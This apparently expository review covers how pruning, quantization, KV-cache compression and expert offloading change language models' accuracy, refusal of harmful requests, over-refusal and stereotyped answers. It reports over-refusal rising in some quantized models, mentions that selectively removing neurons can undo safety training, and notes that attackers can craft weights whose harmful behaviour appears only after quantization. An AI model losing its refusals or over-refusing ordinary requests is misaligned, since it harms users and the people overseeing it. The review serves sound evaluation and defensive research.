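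A pruned large model may perform no better than a smaller unpruned one. Jaiswal and colleagues pruned Vicuna-13B until it had as many weights as Vicuna-7B. The best pruned version scored 46.3% on MMLU, against 46.7% for the unpruned 7B model.

Pruning is more useful for speed and can be combined with quantization. Lucas and colleagues applied the 2:4 pattern to the first and last thirds of a model's layers and stored the weights in FP8. Output rose from 1,426 to 1,675 tokens per second, with 94.0% accuracy, though some of the added speed probably came from FP8.

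### Recovery by retraining

Removing layers can cause severe damage, and retraining repairs only part of it. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pruned model's answer to a problem about 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day. The model laid out the right steps but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then made another mistake when multiplying by seven and answered 2,448 eggs a week instead of 1,344.

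They retrained pruned models on the unpruned originals' answers to GSM8K's training problems, which should favor recovery on GSM8K. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, but the original scored 79.3%. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the original, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

Easier tests can overstate how well a pruned model has recovered. After retraining on general instructions, a Llama model with a quarter of its layers removed kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63% on tests that require writing out a solution or a summary. Removing only a few layers did much less harm but also saved less time.

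More training does not guarantee recovery either. Minitron-Depth, a public model from Nvidia, has half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and was trained to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further on instructions, it kept 49% of the original's GSM8K score. *UniComp* found that Minitron-Depth kept 92% of the original's performance on knowledge tests but only 47% on reasoning. Nvidia reported better results after additional training on math, code and human preferences, so these figures do not show that the loss is permanent.

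### Refusals after pruning

The weights that matter least for ordinary text may still matter for safety. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) notes that removing a small number of neurons can undo much of a model's safety training. That result comes from choosing the neurons deliberately, so it does not show what ordinary pruning will do.

In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary magnitude pruning on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and compared the pruned version's refusals with the original's. The table shows the results at 20% sparsity. New refusals were calculated as all changed outcomes minus lost refusals.

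| Model | Changed outcomes | Refusals lost | New refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 44 | 40 |

At 10% sparsity, the six models lost 28 refusals and gained 35, which is almost no net change. The researchers conclude that compression systematically weakens safeguards, but this result looks more like the answer flips at equal accuracy, where individual answers change while the total stays about the same. The lost refusals still matter because a user can now get help with requests that the original model declined, and a stable refusal rate would not show this.

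The counts are also rough because a program classed any response containing a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal. It could therefore misclassify harmful instructions that included a warning.

Hasan and colleagues found that moderate pruning can make a model safer. They combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Removing 20% of the weights in the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-chat raised its refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. With 30% removed, it refused less often than the original model. Vicuna also improved with up to 20% of these weights removed, but Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed.

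They suggest that pruning makes the model less easily distracted by the story around a harmful request. Two further tests add little support. On another set of 5,720 jailbreak prompts, refusals rose only from 5,699 to 5,706 at 20% sparsity, since the original model already refused nearly all of them. Against automatically generated attacks, the 30% version resisted all ten attempts, but the 40% version resisted only six, the same as the original.

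These results do not contradict those of Li, Huang and colleagues, who used plain requests and pruned nearly the whole model by magnitude. Hasan and colleagues instead used disguised requests and pruned only the attention layers with Wanda, after finding that pruning other parts improved safety less. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports a larger gain, with refusals rising from 55.7% to 93.2% on one set of harmful prompts. However, its method deliberately removes weights linked to unsafe output, so this result does not show that pruning a model to save memory will make it safer.

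## Experiments on refusals and bias after quantization

A quantized model can score as well as its original on ordinary quality tests and still comply with many harmful requests that the original refused. Other models keep nearly all their refusals at 4 bits. The outcome depends on the model, the quantization method and whether the method compresses the weights or the KV cache. Quantization also introduces stereotypes into some answers and removes them from others, but at 4 bits these changes largely cancel out in total scores.

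### Fewer refusals at stable quality

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether checking a quantized model's quality makes it unnecessary to test its safety. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format: six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights, each at up to seven GGUF precisions, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ versions at 4 bits. Each was tested on about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts, the latter including harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

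Kadadekar classed a version as a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this rule:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
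| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth version, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed the rule because its quality fell by 2.1 points. None of the 16 GGUF files at 5 to 8 bits met the rule, and their refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points, as measured by a language model judge. None of the six 4-bit GGUF files met it either, although Kadadekar rejected one after further safety checks. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them.

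The exact size of these drops is uncertain. Kadadekar counted refusals with a program that matches typical phrases and with a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, and the two counts differed by 65 points for one version. By the judge's count, the largest change was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, but only 8.2 for Q3_K_S, so the Q3_K_S case in the table would not meet the 10-point threshold. Labels from a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the first judge's on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, and Kadadekar reports that using them changed none of the ten classifications.

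The comparison between formats is weaker evidence because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files with one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions with two others. Rounding to 4 bits would not normally raise a small model's quality score by 8 points, so the software or its prompt formatting may have contributed to both the higher score and the lost refusals. The results show that a quality score can rise while refusals fall sharply, but they do not prove that AWQ and GPTQ are inherently less safe than GGUF.

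Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the versions of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This would be expected if quality and safety were unrelated, since random signs would agree across all six models only 1 time in 32.

### A screen based on refusal wording

Safety-trained models often refuse in the same few phrases. Kadadekar found that versions with fewer refusals also tended to word the remaining ones less consistently, and built a screen from four changes relative to the original:

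- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings per refusal
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- the average length of a refusal

The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines them:

$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the size of each change, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study, and $w_i$ is larger for changes that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals that used the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the number of different openings rose by about 40 per 100 refusals, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The index for this version was 0.43.

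With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged 22 of the 45 quantized versions, including all nine hidden dangers and the near miss. The best single measure, the number of different openings, caught nine of those ten. Recalculating the screen's weights with each version left out in turn gave the same result as the full screen, but Kadadekar had already chosen the four measures and the cutoff using all the data. Catching all ten is also statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

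The study's models had at most about 7 billion weights, both judges were language models, and the prompts were single messages in English. The screen also saves little work, because it needs the model's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those replies can count the lost refusals directly.

### Lost refusals with a compressed KV cache

Weights are not the only place where rounding can affect safety. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights of eleven chat models at 16 bits and quantized only the KV cache. For each model, they measured the share of lost refusals:

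$$\frac{\text{requests the original refused and the compressed model answered}}{\text{requests the original refused}}$$

The next table gives this share on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, along with perplexity as a multiple of the original.

| Model | Perplexity, 4-bit cache | Refusals lost, 4-bit (%) | Perplexity, 3-bit cache | Refusals lost, 3-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 1.19× | 4.8 | 4.9× | 43.7 |
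| Mistral-7B | 1.03× | 15.2 | 1.35× | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.09× | 3.7 | 9.1× | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,900× | 90.3 | 10,700× | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12× | 0.8 | 4.8× | 1.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.02× | 0.2 | 1.52× | 0.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.03× | 5.4 | 1.26× | 20.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.02× | 0.0 | 1.20× | 1.2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.03× | 1.8 | 2.4× | 2.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (46.7B) | 1.10× | 10.6 | 2.6× | 11.4 |
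| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.10× | 0.2 | 3.6× | 1.2 |

Mistral-7B is the clearest case of silent degradation. With a 4-bit cache, its perplexity rose by only 3%, and its refusals barely changed, from 328 (63.1%) to 322 (61.9%). The compressed model complied with 50 requests that the original had refused and refused 44 that the original had answered, but the totals show only a net loss of six refusals. The pruned models that Li, Huang and colleagues tested also lost some refusals and gained others.

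Qwen2.5-7B lost far more refusals, but its perplexity rose about 6,900-fold, so any routine check would have caught the failure. At that perplexity, much of its output is probably nonsense, which makes the labels "refused" and "complied" hard to interpret. The collapse resembles that of the distilled 7B Qwen, which has very large key values.

Perplexity can also overstate the loss of refusals. A 3-bit cache raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity almost fivefold, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. At 2 bits, all eleven models lost at least half of their refusals.

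Cache compression can make a model lose refusals even at 8 bits. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, with two FP8 cache formats. The model lost 30.3% of its refusals with the format that has 5 exponent bits and 2 significand bits, and 7.1% with the one that has 4 and 3. It lost 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced values. Operators therefore can't predict how many refusals a model will lose from the cache's bit width alone.

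### Why refusals may be more fragile than fluency

Xu and colleagues explain the difference between perplexity and refusals geometrically. A model represents text internally as vectors of thousands of numbers. Earlier research had found that refusal depends on only a few directions, each a particular weighted combination of those numbers. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on the whole vector.

They define the energy in a direction as the square of the vector's value along it. Let $\alpha$ be the average energy in the refusal directions divided by the average energy per dimension of the whole vector. If rounding spreads its noise evenly over all dimensions, the signal-to-noise ratios are related by

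$$\text{SNR}_{\text{refusal}} = \alpha \cdot \text{SNR}_{\text{whole}}$$

Suppose the average energy per dimension is 1 and rounding adds noise with an energy of 0.001 to each dimension. The signal-to-noise ratio for the whole vector is 1,000, so the typical error is about 3% of the typical value. If a refusal direction has an energy of 0.01, its signal-to-noise ratio is 10, and the typical error along it is about 32% of the typical value. The same rounding could then barely change word prediction but reverse a close decision to refuse.

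Xu and colleagues put $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01, which would make refusals 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive to noise than the representation as a whole. But having few refusal directions makes refusals fragile only if those directions also carry far less energy than average.

Outliers are another part of the explanation. A channel is one entry in a key or value vector. If all the channels in a layer share one scale, the channel with the widest range reduces the precision of the narrower ones, just as a large weight reduces the precision of small weights that share its scale.

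### Diagnosing and repairing the cache

This reasoning led Xu and colleagues to a diagnostic called Per-Channel Reduction (PCR). They first quantize one layer's cache at a time and find the layer that loses the most refusals. They then quantize that layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel, and calculate

$$\text{PCR} = 1-\frac{\text{share of refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{share of refusals lost with a shared scale}}$$

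A high score suggests that refusals depend on small channels that lose precision because of the outliers. A low score suggests that they depend on the outlier channels themselves, which a shared scale already represents well, so separate scales can't help much.

A formula for rounding error makes the same distinction. The variance of the error grows with the square of the range, so separate scales reduce it in the refusal channels by a share of

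$$1-\frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

where $R$ is the widest range in the layer and $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average squared range of the channels that matter for refusal. If $R$ is 70 and those channels have ranges of 7, separate scales remove 99% of the error variance. If their ranges are 63, separate scales remove only 19%.

The diagnostic also quantizes each layer alone and counts how many cause the model to lose more than 10% of its refusals, because fixing one layer helps little if the damage is widespread. No layer in Gemma-2-9B did, compared with 33 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B. Depending on this count and the diagnostic's other result, the repair either gives each group of 64 channels its own scale or keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The repair requires no training, and the whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

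| Model | Cache bits | PCR (%) | Repair | Refusals lost before (%) | Refusals lost after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 54.5 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 76.9 | One scale per 64 channels | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 87.5 | One scale per 64 channels | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 55.6 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 50.0 | One scale per 64 channels | 19.9 | 5.4 |
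| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 100.0 | One scale per 64 channels | 91.8 | 2.7 |

The repairs work, but the choice of repair matters. With smaller quantization groups, Qwen2.5-7B still lost 88.2% of its refusals, whereas protecting its first two layers restored nearly all of them and increased the cache's memory use by only 7%. The repair for Phi-3.5-mini increased memory use by 47%. Keys seem to matter more than values, since quantizing only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage in eight of nine models.

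There is less evidence for the score itself. Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen2.5-7B have similar scores but received different repairs. Gemma's perfect score is based on about three refusals out of 56 that the model lost when its most sensitive layer had a shared scale. No model scored below 50%, so the study has no clear example of refusals that depend mainly on outlier channels.

The score was also a poor predictor of how much KIVI would help. KIVI is an existing cache quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale. Compared with simpler rounding at 2 bits, it reduced lost refusals by 97% in both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B, but by only 22% in DeepSeek-7B. The reduction was about the same in Qwen2.5-7B, although DeepSeek's score was much higher than Qwen's.

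### Internal measurements that missed the failures

None of the four internal measurements Kadadekar tried on 17 versions of the six models could distinguish the versions that had dangerously lost refusals from the safe ones. In every quantized version, the refusal direction was almost parallel to the original's (a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), even where refusals had collapsed. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token and in its general confidence didn't distinguish the dangerous versions either. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was equally true of the versions that stayed safe.

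These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because a direction can stay the same while the model's value along it becomes too small or too noisy to trigger a refusal. Kadadekar leaves the strength of the refusal direction to future work. PCR is also a different kind of test, since it changes the rounding and counts the resulting refusals. Xu and colleagues also found that the rounding error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times stronger in a model with a low PCR than in one with a high PCR. However, they compared only two models, and they quantized the cache, whereas Kadadekar quantized weights.

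### Refusing harmless requests

Quantization can also make a model refuse requests that it should answer. XSTest measures this over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average over-refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. The 4-bit average stayed close to the 16-bit average because large changes in individual models offset each other. Over-refusal rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, but fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. At 8 bits, no model's rate changed significantly.

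With a 4-bit KV cache, over-refusal changed by 2 points or less in ten of the eleven models that Xu and colleagues tested, and the exception was again Qwen2.5-7B. At 2 bits, most models refused more safe prompts and complied with more unsafe ones. Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts that it had previously refused. It had largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

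### Stereotyped answers that cancel out

Quantization can also change many of a model's answers on bias tests without significantly changing its total score. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 datasets. On a test of multi-turn conversations, 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the total bias score did not change significantly. When total scores did change significantly, they were equally likely to rise or fall.

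The answers that changed were mostly ones the original model had been unsure about, as expected from their small decision margins. Answers with high uncertainty changed 10 to 20% of the time, while those with low uncertainty changed less than 2% of the time on most datasets. Simple 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the total bias scores, compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable, although the largest tested had only 14 billion weights.

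Changes that cancel out overall can still affect particular groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points, while biased answers about men rose by 7. Hua and colleagues also report changes as large as −14.1 and +18.6 points, but these come from different models, and picking the extremes from many combinations exaggerates the usual effect. The 21% figure is also uncertain because it relies on an automatic judge that overcounted changes on some datasets. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, 13 to 14% of answers changed.

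### A rise in stereotypes at 3 bits

BBQ's ambiguous questions mention people from different social groups and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell, so the right answer is always "unknown". In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models 12,148 of these questions, five times each at every precision. Among the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer, they counted those on which the quantized model chose it at least once.

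| Model | New stereotypes, 8-bit (%) | New stereotypes, 4-bit (%) | New stereotypes, 3-bit (%) | Perplexity, 4-bit | Perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 3.4 | 21.1 | +10.5% | +83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | +4.0% | +27.5% |

Some of these answers would have appeared by chance if the 16-bit models had answered five more times. The 8-bit rates suggest that chance explains less than 1 point of the increase at 3 bits, so most of that increase is real. Perplexity predicted the increase poorly. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B had the smallest increase in perplexity but almost three times as many new stereotypes as Qwen2.5-7B.

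The counts leave out questions on which a stereotype disappeared, but stereotyped answers also increased overall. Their average share rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, while the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization weakens the models' learned tendency to withhold judgment. Hua and colleagues found no overall increase in bias, but they did not test 3-bit models, where Rath and Maliakkal found most of the increase.

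### Stable refusals with biased open-ended answers

A model quantized to very low precision can still refuse harmful requests but give stereotyped answers. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B in versions down to about 1.1 bits per weight. At every quantized precision, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and about a third of the prompts that test for over-refusal, and it chose the unbiased answer on about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions. Yet when it answered open-ended questions in eight languages, an independent judge found a stereotype in roughly one answer in four.

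The evidence that quantization increases bias is mixed, although Ferrara describes increased bias as its main side effect. The rate of stereotyped answers was nearly flat according to an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit. A smaller judge from the same family as the tested model reported an increase from 4.2% to 7.8%, but its ratings did not correlate with those of two independent judges.

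A second test, in which the model continued biased texts, gives better evidence of an increase. The independent judge found bias in 13.5% of the continuations at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits, with about 960 continuations at each precision. Ferrara also screened five model families and found no change larger than the margin of error. Ferrara says *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping in generated text but reduced toxicity, so a low rate of toxic language does not show that a compressed model's answers are free of stereotypes.

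### Protecting safety during quantization

The losses described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also prepare weights so that harmful behavior appears only after someone quantizes them.

Most quantization methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible, without giving extra importance to safety. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim. Their method adjusts how the model's weights and activations are scaled and rotated before rounding, and it uses two reference models: the safety-trained original and the earlier pre-trained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. It minimizes

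$$L = L_{\text{pull}} - 0.75\,L_{\text{push}}$$

$L_{\text{pull}}$ is the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and the quantized one, over the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model gives the highest probability. Minimizing it keeps the two models close. $L_{\text{push}}$ is the divergence between the pre-trained model and the quantized one, over the 500 tokens on which the pre-trained and safety-trained models differ most. Because $L_{\text{push}}$ has a minus sign in the loss, minimizing the loss moves the quantized model away from the pre-trained model where later training had changed it most. The method needs ordinary calibration text but no safety examples.

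With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, compared with 57.5% under the best competing method and 62.6% for the original model. Its perplexity was slightly worse than under that competing method (8.41 against 8.29), so selecting by perplexity would have favored the version with the lower safety score. The gain was only 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. Lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 also reduced the Llama-3.1 score to 58.1%. SafetyBench does not measure refusals, but in a separate comparison, Qwen2-7B resisted harmful AdvBench requests better with this method than with competing ones.

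Wee and colleagues describe another approach, Q-resafe, which retrains a model after quantization to recover its safety behavior. It requires extra curated data, and it saves less memory because it keeps some weights at higher precision.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair safety damage from fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, especially if the training data contains harmful examples. They first find a boundary in each layer of the original model that separates its internal responses to harmless and harmful requests. They then choose the fine-tuned model's rounding settings to preserve its internal responses to harmless requests and push those to harmful requests back across the boundary.

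One experiment tested a repair method on Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning on data with up to 20% harmful examples. Across five data mixtures, the method lowered the average harmfulness score from 37.3% to 7.6% with 8-bit weights and activations, compared with 12.7% for the best alternative. Average accuracy on MMLU was 47.2%, against 47.9% without the repair. The repair took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Because the damage came from fine-tuning, the experiment does not test whether the method can restore refusals lost through quantization.

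## Effects of offloading and of hardware differences

Plain offloading only slows a model down, but the shortcuts that many systems use to save time can reduce accuracy. With one such system, accuracy on grade-school science questions fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. Even without shortcuts, the same weights often give different answers on different hardware or software, though overall accuracy is usually no lower.

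### Exact offloading

Offloading suits mixture-of-experts models because each token needs only a few experts, and the rest can stay in ordinary memory. A small part of the model called the router scores the experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores. *COPE* (2026), a study of offloading speed, calls offloading exact when the system runs exactly the experts that the model's own router chooses and keeps the weights at their stored precision. The choice of which experts to keep on the graphics processor then affects only the waiting time. Some exact systems run a missing expert on the ordinary processor instead of copying it to the graphics processor, which can cause small rounding differences.

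Waiting for offloaded weights can slow a model considerably. *HOBBIT* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that copying one layer of Mixtral-8x7B to a consumer graphics card takes about 80 milliseconds, while computing it takes about 3. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (Huang, 2026) measured a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B, at 6.8 milliseconds per token with all its experts on the graphics processor, 24.7 with half and 42.5 with a quarter.

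Better caching can reduce the delay without changing the calculation. *Fewer Expert Transfers Without Changing Routing* (2026) reports that removing the least recently used expert required 2.1 times as many copies as removing the one whose next use was farthest away. A running system has to predict those future uses, so it may not save as much.

### What happens when an expert is missing

Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.7 and expert B a weight of 0.3 for a token's internal vector $x$. The layer should then compute

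$$y = 0.7\,E_A(x) + 0.3\,E_B(x)$$

where $E_A(x)$ and $E_B(x)$ are the two experts' outputs. A is on the graphics processor, but B is in ordinary memory. An exact system copies B, which takes about 10 milliseconds, and then computes the sum. Approximate systems avoid some or all of this wait.

HOBBIT may load a low-precision copy of B or skip it. For each chosen expert, it adds up the weights of the chosen experts ranked above it. This sum is 0 for A, so A always keeps full precision, and 0.7 for B. On Mixtral, HOBBIT loads an expert at full precision if the sum is at most 0.6, loads a 4-bit copy if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and skips the expert if it is higher. HOBBIT therefore loads B as a 4-bit copy, which takes about a quarter as long as loading it at full precision. If the weights were 0.95 and 0.05, it would skip B. With these thresholds, 67% of the chosen experts keep full precision,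 30% qualify for a low-precision copy and 3% qualify for skipping.

*BuddyMoE* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces B with an expert that is already loaded. The method runs sample text through the model and lists the experts that the router often picks together with B. At run time, the system uses the highest-ranked available expert on that list, unless the router scores particular experts much higher than the rest for that token or too many of the needed experts are missing. Frequent joint use is only indirect evidence that two experts are interchangeable, since they may complement each other.

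*MoE-CORE* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) loads missing experts exactly by default but offers substitution as an option for those with low scores. It gives the example of a layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where the last expert chosen scored 2.5010% and the first one rejected scored 2.4493%. The router gave the two experts nearly equal scores, but they could still produce different outputs.

Another shortcut, which Huang studied, adds a bonus to the scores of loaded experts, changing the router's choice before any expert is found missing. If B isn't loaded and scores 2.0, and a loaded expert C scores 1.7, a bonus of 0.5 makes the router choose C. The model's output then depends on which experts happen to be loaded. If the system also fetches experts in advance, the output can depend on how fast the copies arrive. When Huang changed only the number of copies in progress at once, perplexity moved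 from 8.76 to 8.63, and repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.05. Results from a test on an idle machine might therefore not hold for the same system under load. Huang's own method bases the bonus on a list that depends only on the text so far, so slow copying delays the output but doesn't change it.

*RapidMoE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps a coarse version of every expert, at about 1.75 bits per weight, on the graphics processor. It keeps a correction of about 2.5 bits per weight for much of each expert in ordinary memory. It uses the corrected version for the experts with the largest router weights and the coarse version for the others.

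Similar shortcuts exist for models without experts. PowerInfer and Apple's "LLM in a flash", both from 2023, use small predictors to guess which neurons will output zero, and skip the corresponding weights. Skipping them doesn't change the result unless a guess is wrong, in which case part of the calculation is lost.

### Accuracy with approximate offloading

The table compares each system with a version that does not use the shortcut. For RapidMoE, that version is a 4-bit Q4_K_M file rather than the full-precision reference. ARC is a multiple-choice science test, and BBH is a set of difficult tasks that the model answers with written reasoning.

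| System | Shortcut | Model | Test | Without shortcut (%) | With shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOBBIT | 4-bit copies of some experts | Mixtral-8x7B | GSM8K | 52 | 51 |
| HOBBIT | 4-bit copies of some experts | Phi-MoE | GSM8K | 83 | 82 |
| BuddyMoE, 75% of experts loaded | Substitution | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | ARC | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| BuddyMoE, 50% loaded | Substitution | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | ARC | 73.5 | 63.5 |
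| BuddyMoE, 37.5% loaded | Substitution | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | ARC | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| Prefetch-steered routing, 50% loaded | Bonus for loaded experts | OLMoE-1B-7B | BBH | 36.0 | 35.1 |
| Prefetch-steered routing, 25% loaded | Bonus for loaded experts | OLMoE-1B-7B | BBH | 36.0 | 33.4 |
| RapidMoE | Coarse versions of some experts | DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

BuddyMoE lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy for a speed gain of 6 to 10%, a loss that Wang, Yang and colleagues call negligible. Those results came from the best settings they tried, which limited substitution to three of the six experts that each token uses. With 75% of the experts loaded, allowing a fourth substitution cut accuracy from 69.5% to 54.0%. When only 37.5% were loaded and the system picked substitutes at random, accuracy was 16%, which is worse than guessing.

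HOBBIT's small losses are more encouraging, but GSM8K solutions are short. *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025) describes mixture-of-experts models as very sensitive to low-bit quantization.

Huang gives the clearest evidence of harm to multi-step reasoning. With a quarter of the experts loaded, all four combinations of method and bonus strength lowered BBH scores, by 1.7 to 4.9 points, though only one of these losses was statistically significant after correction for the many tests. The version that lost 2.6 points ran 2.2 times as fast as exact offloading, a much larger speedup than BuddyMoE's. With half the experts loaded, Huang's method caused no significant loss on any of eight benchmarks.

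RapidMoE is the only one of these systems whose developers tested it on models that reason at length. With RapidMoE, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% on MATH-500, compared with 95.6% for the 4-bit file, and the two scored the same on AIME. Simpler rules for choosing which experts to run at higher precision lowered the AIME score to between 60.0% and 66.7%, a difference of two to four problems out of 30, so some of it may be chance. Skipping the less important experts, instead of running them at lower precision, made accuracy collapse in two other models.

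None of these four evaluations included harmful requests, so they do not show whether the models would still refuse them. Refusal needs separate testing because compressing the KV cache can stop a model from refusing while barely changing its perplexity.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds thousands of products for each internal value, and the order depends on the kernel, the low-level program that does the calculation on a particular chip.

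The order can also depend on other users' requests, because servers process several requests together in a batch and kernels may divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes such variation to batch size when a model runs on a single graphics processor. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines proposed batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch.

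These rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from that token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can also change which experts run. Huang ran OLMoE with exact routing in two programs with different kernels, and the chosen experts differed in 4.75% of cases. The model answered 21% of the GSM8K questions correctly in one program but not in the other, yet its total scores were almost the same, at 32.8% and 33.2%. Numerical differences alone can therefore flip answers, as compression does.

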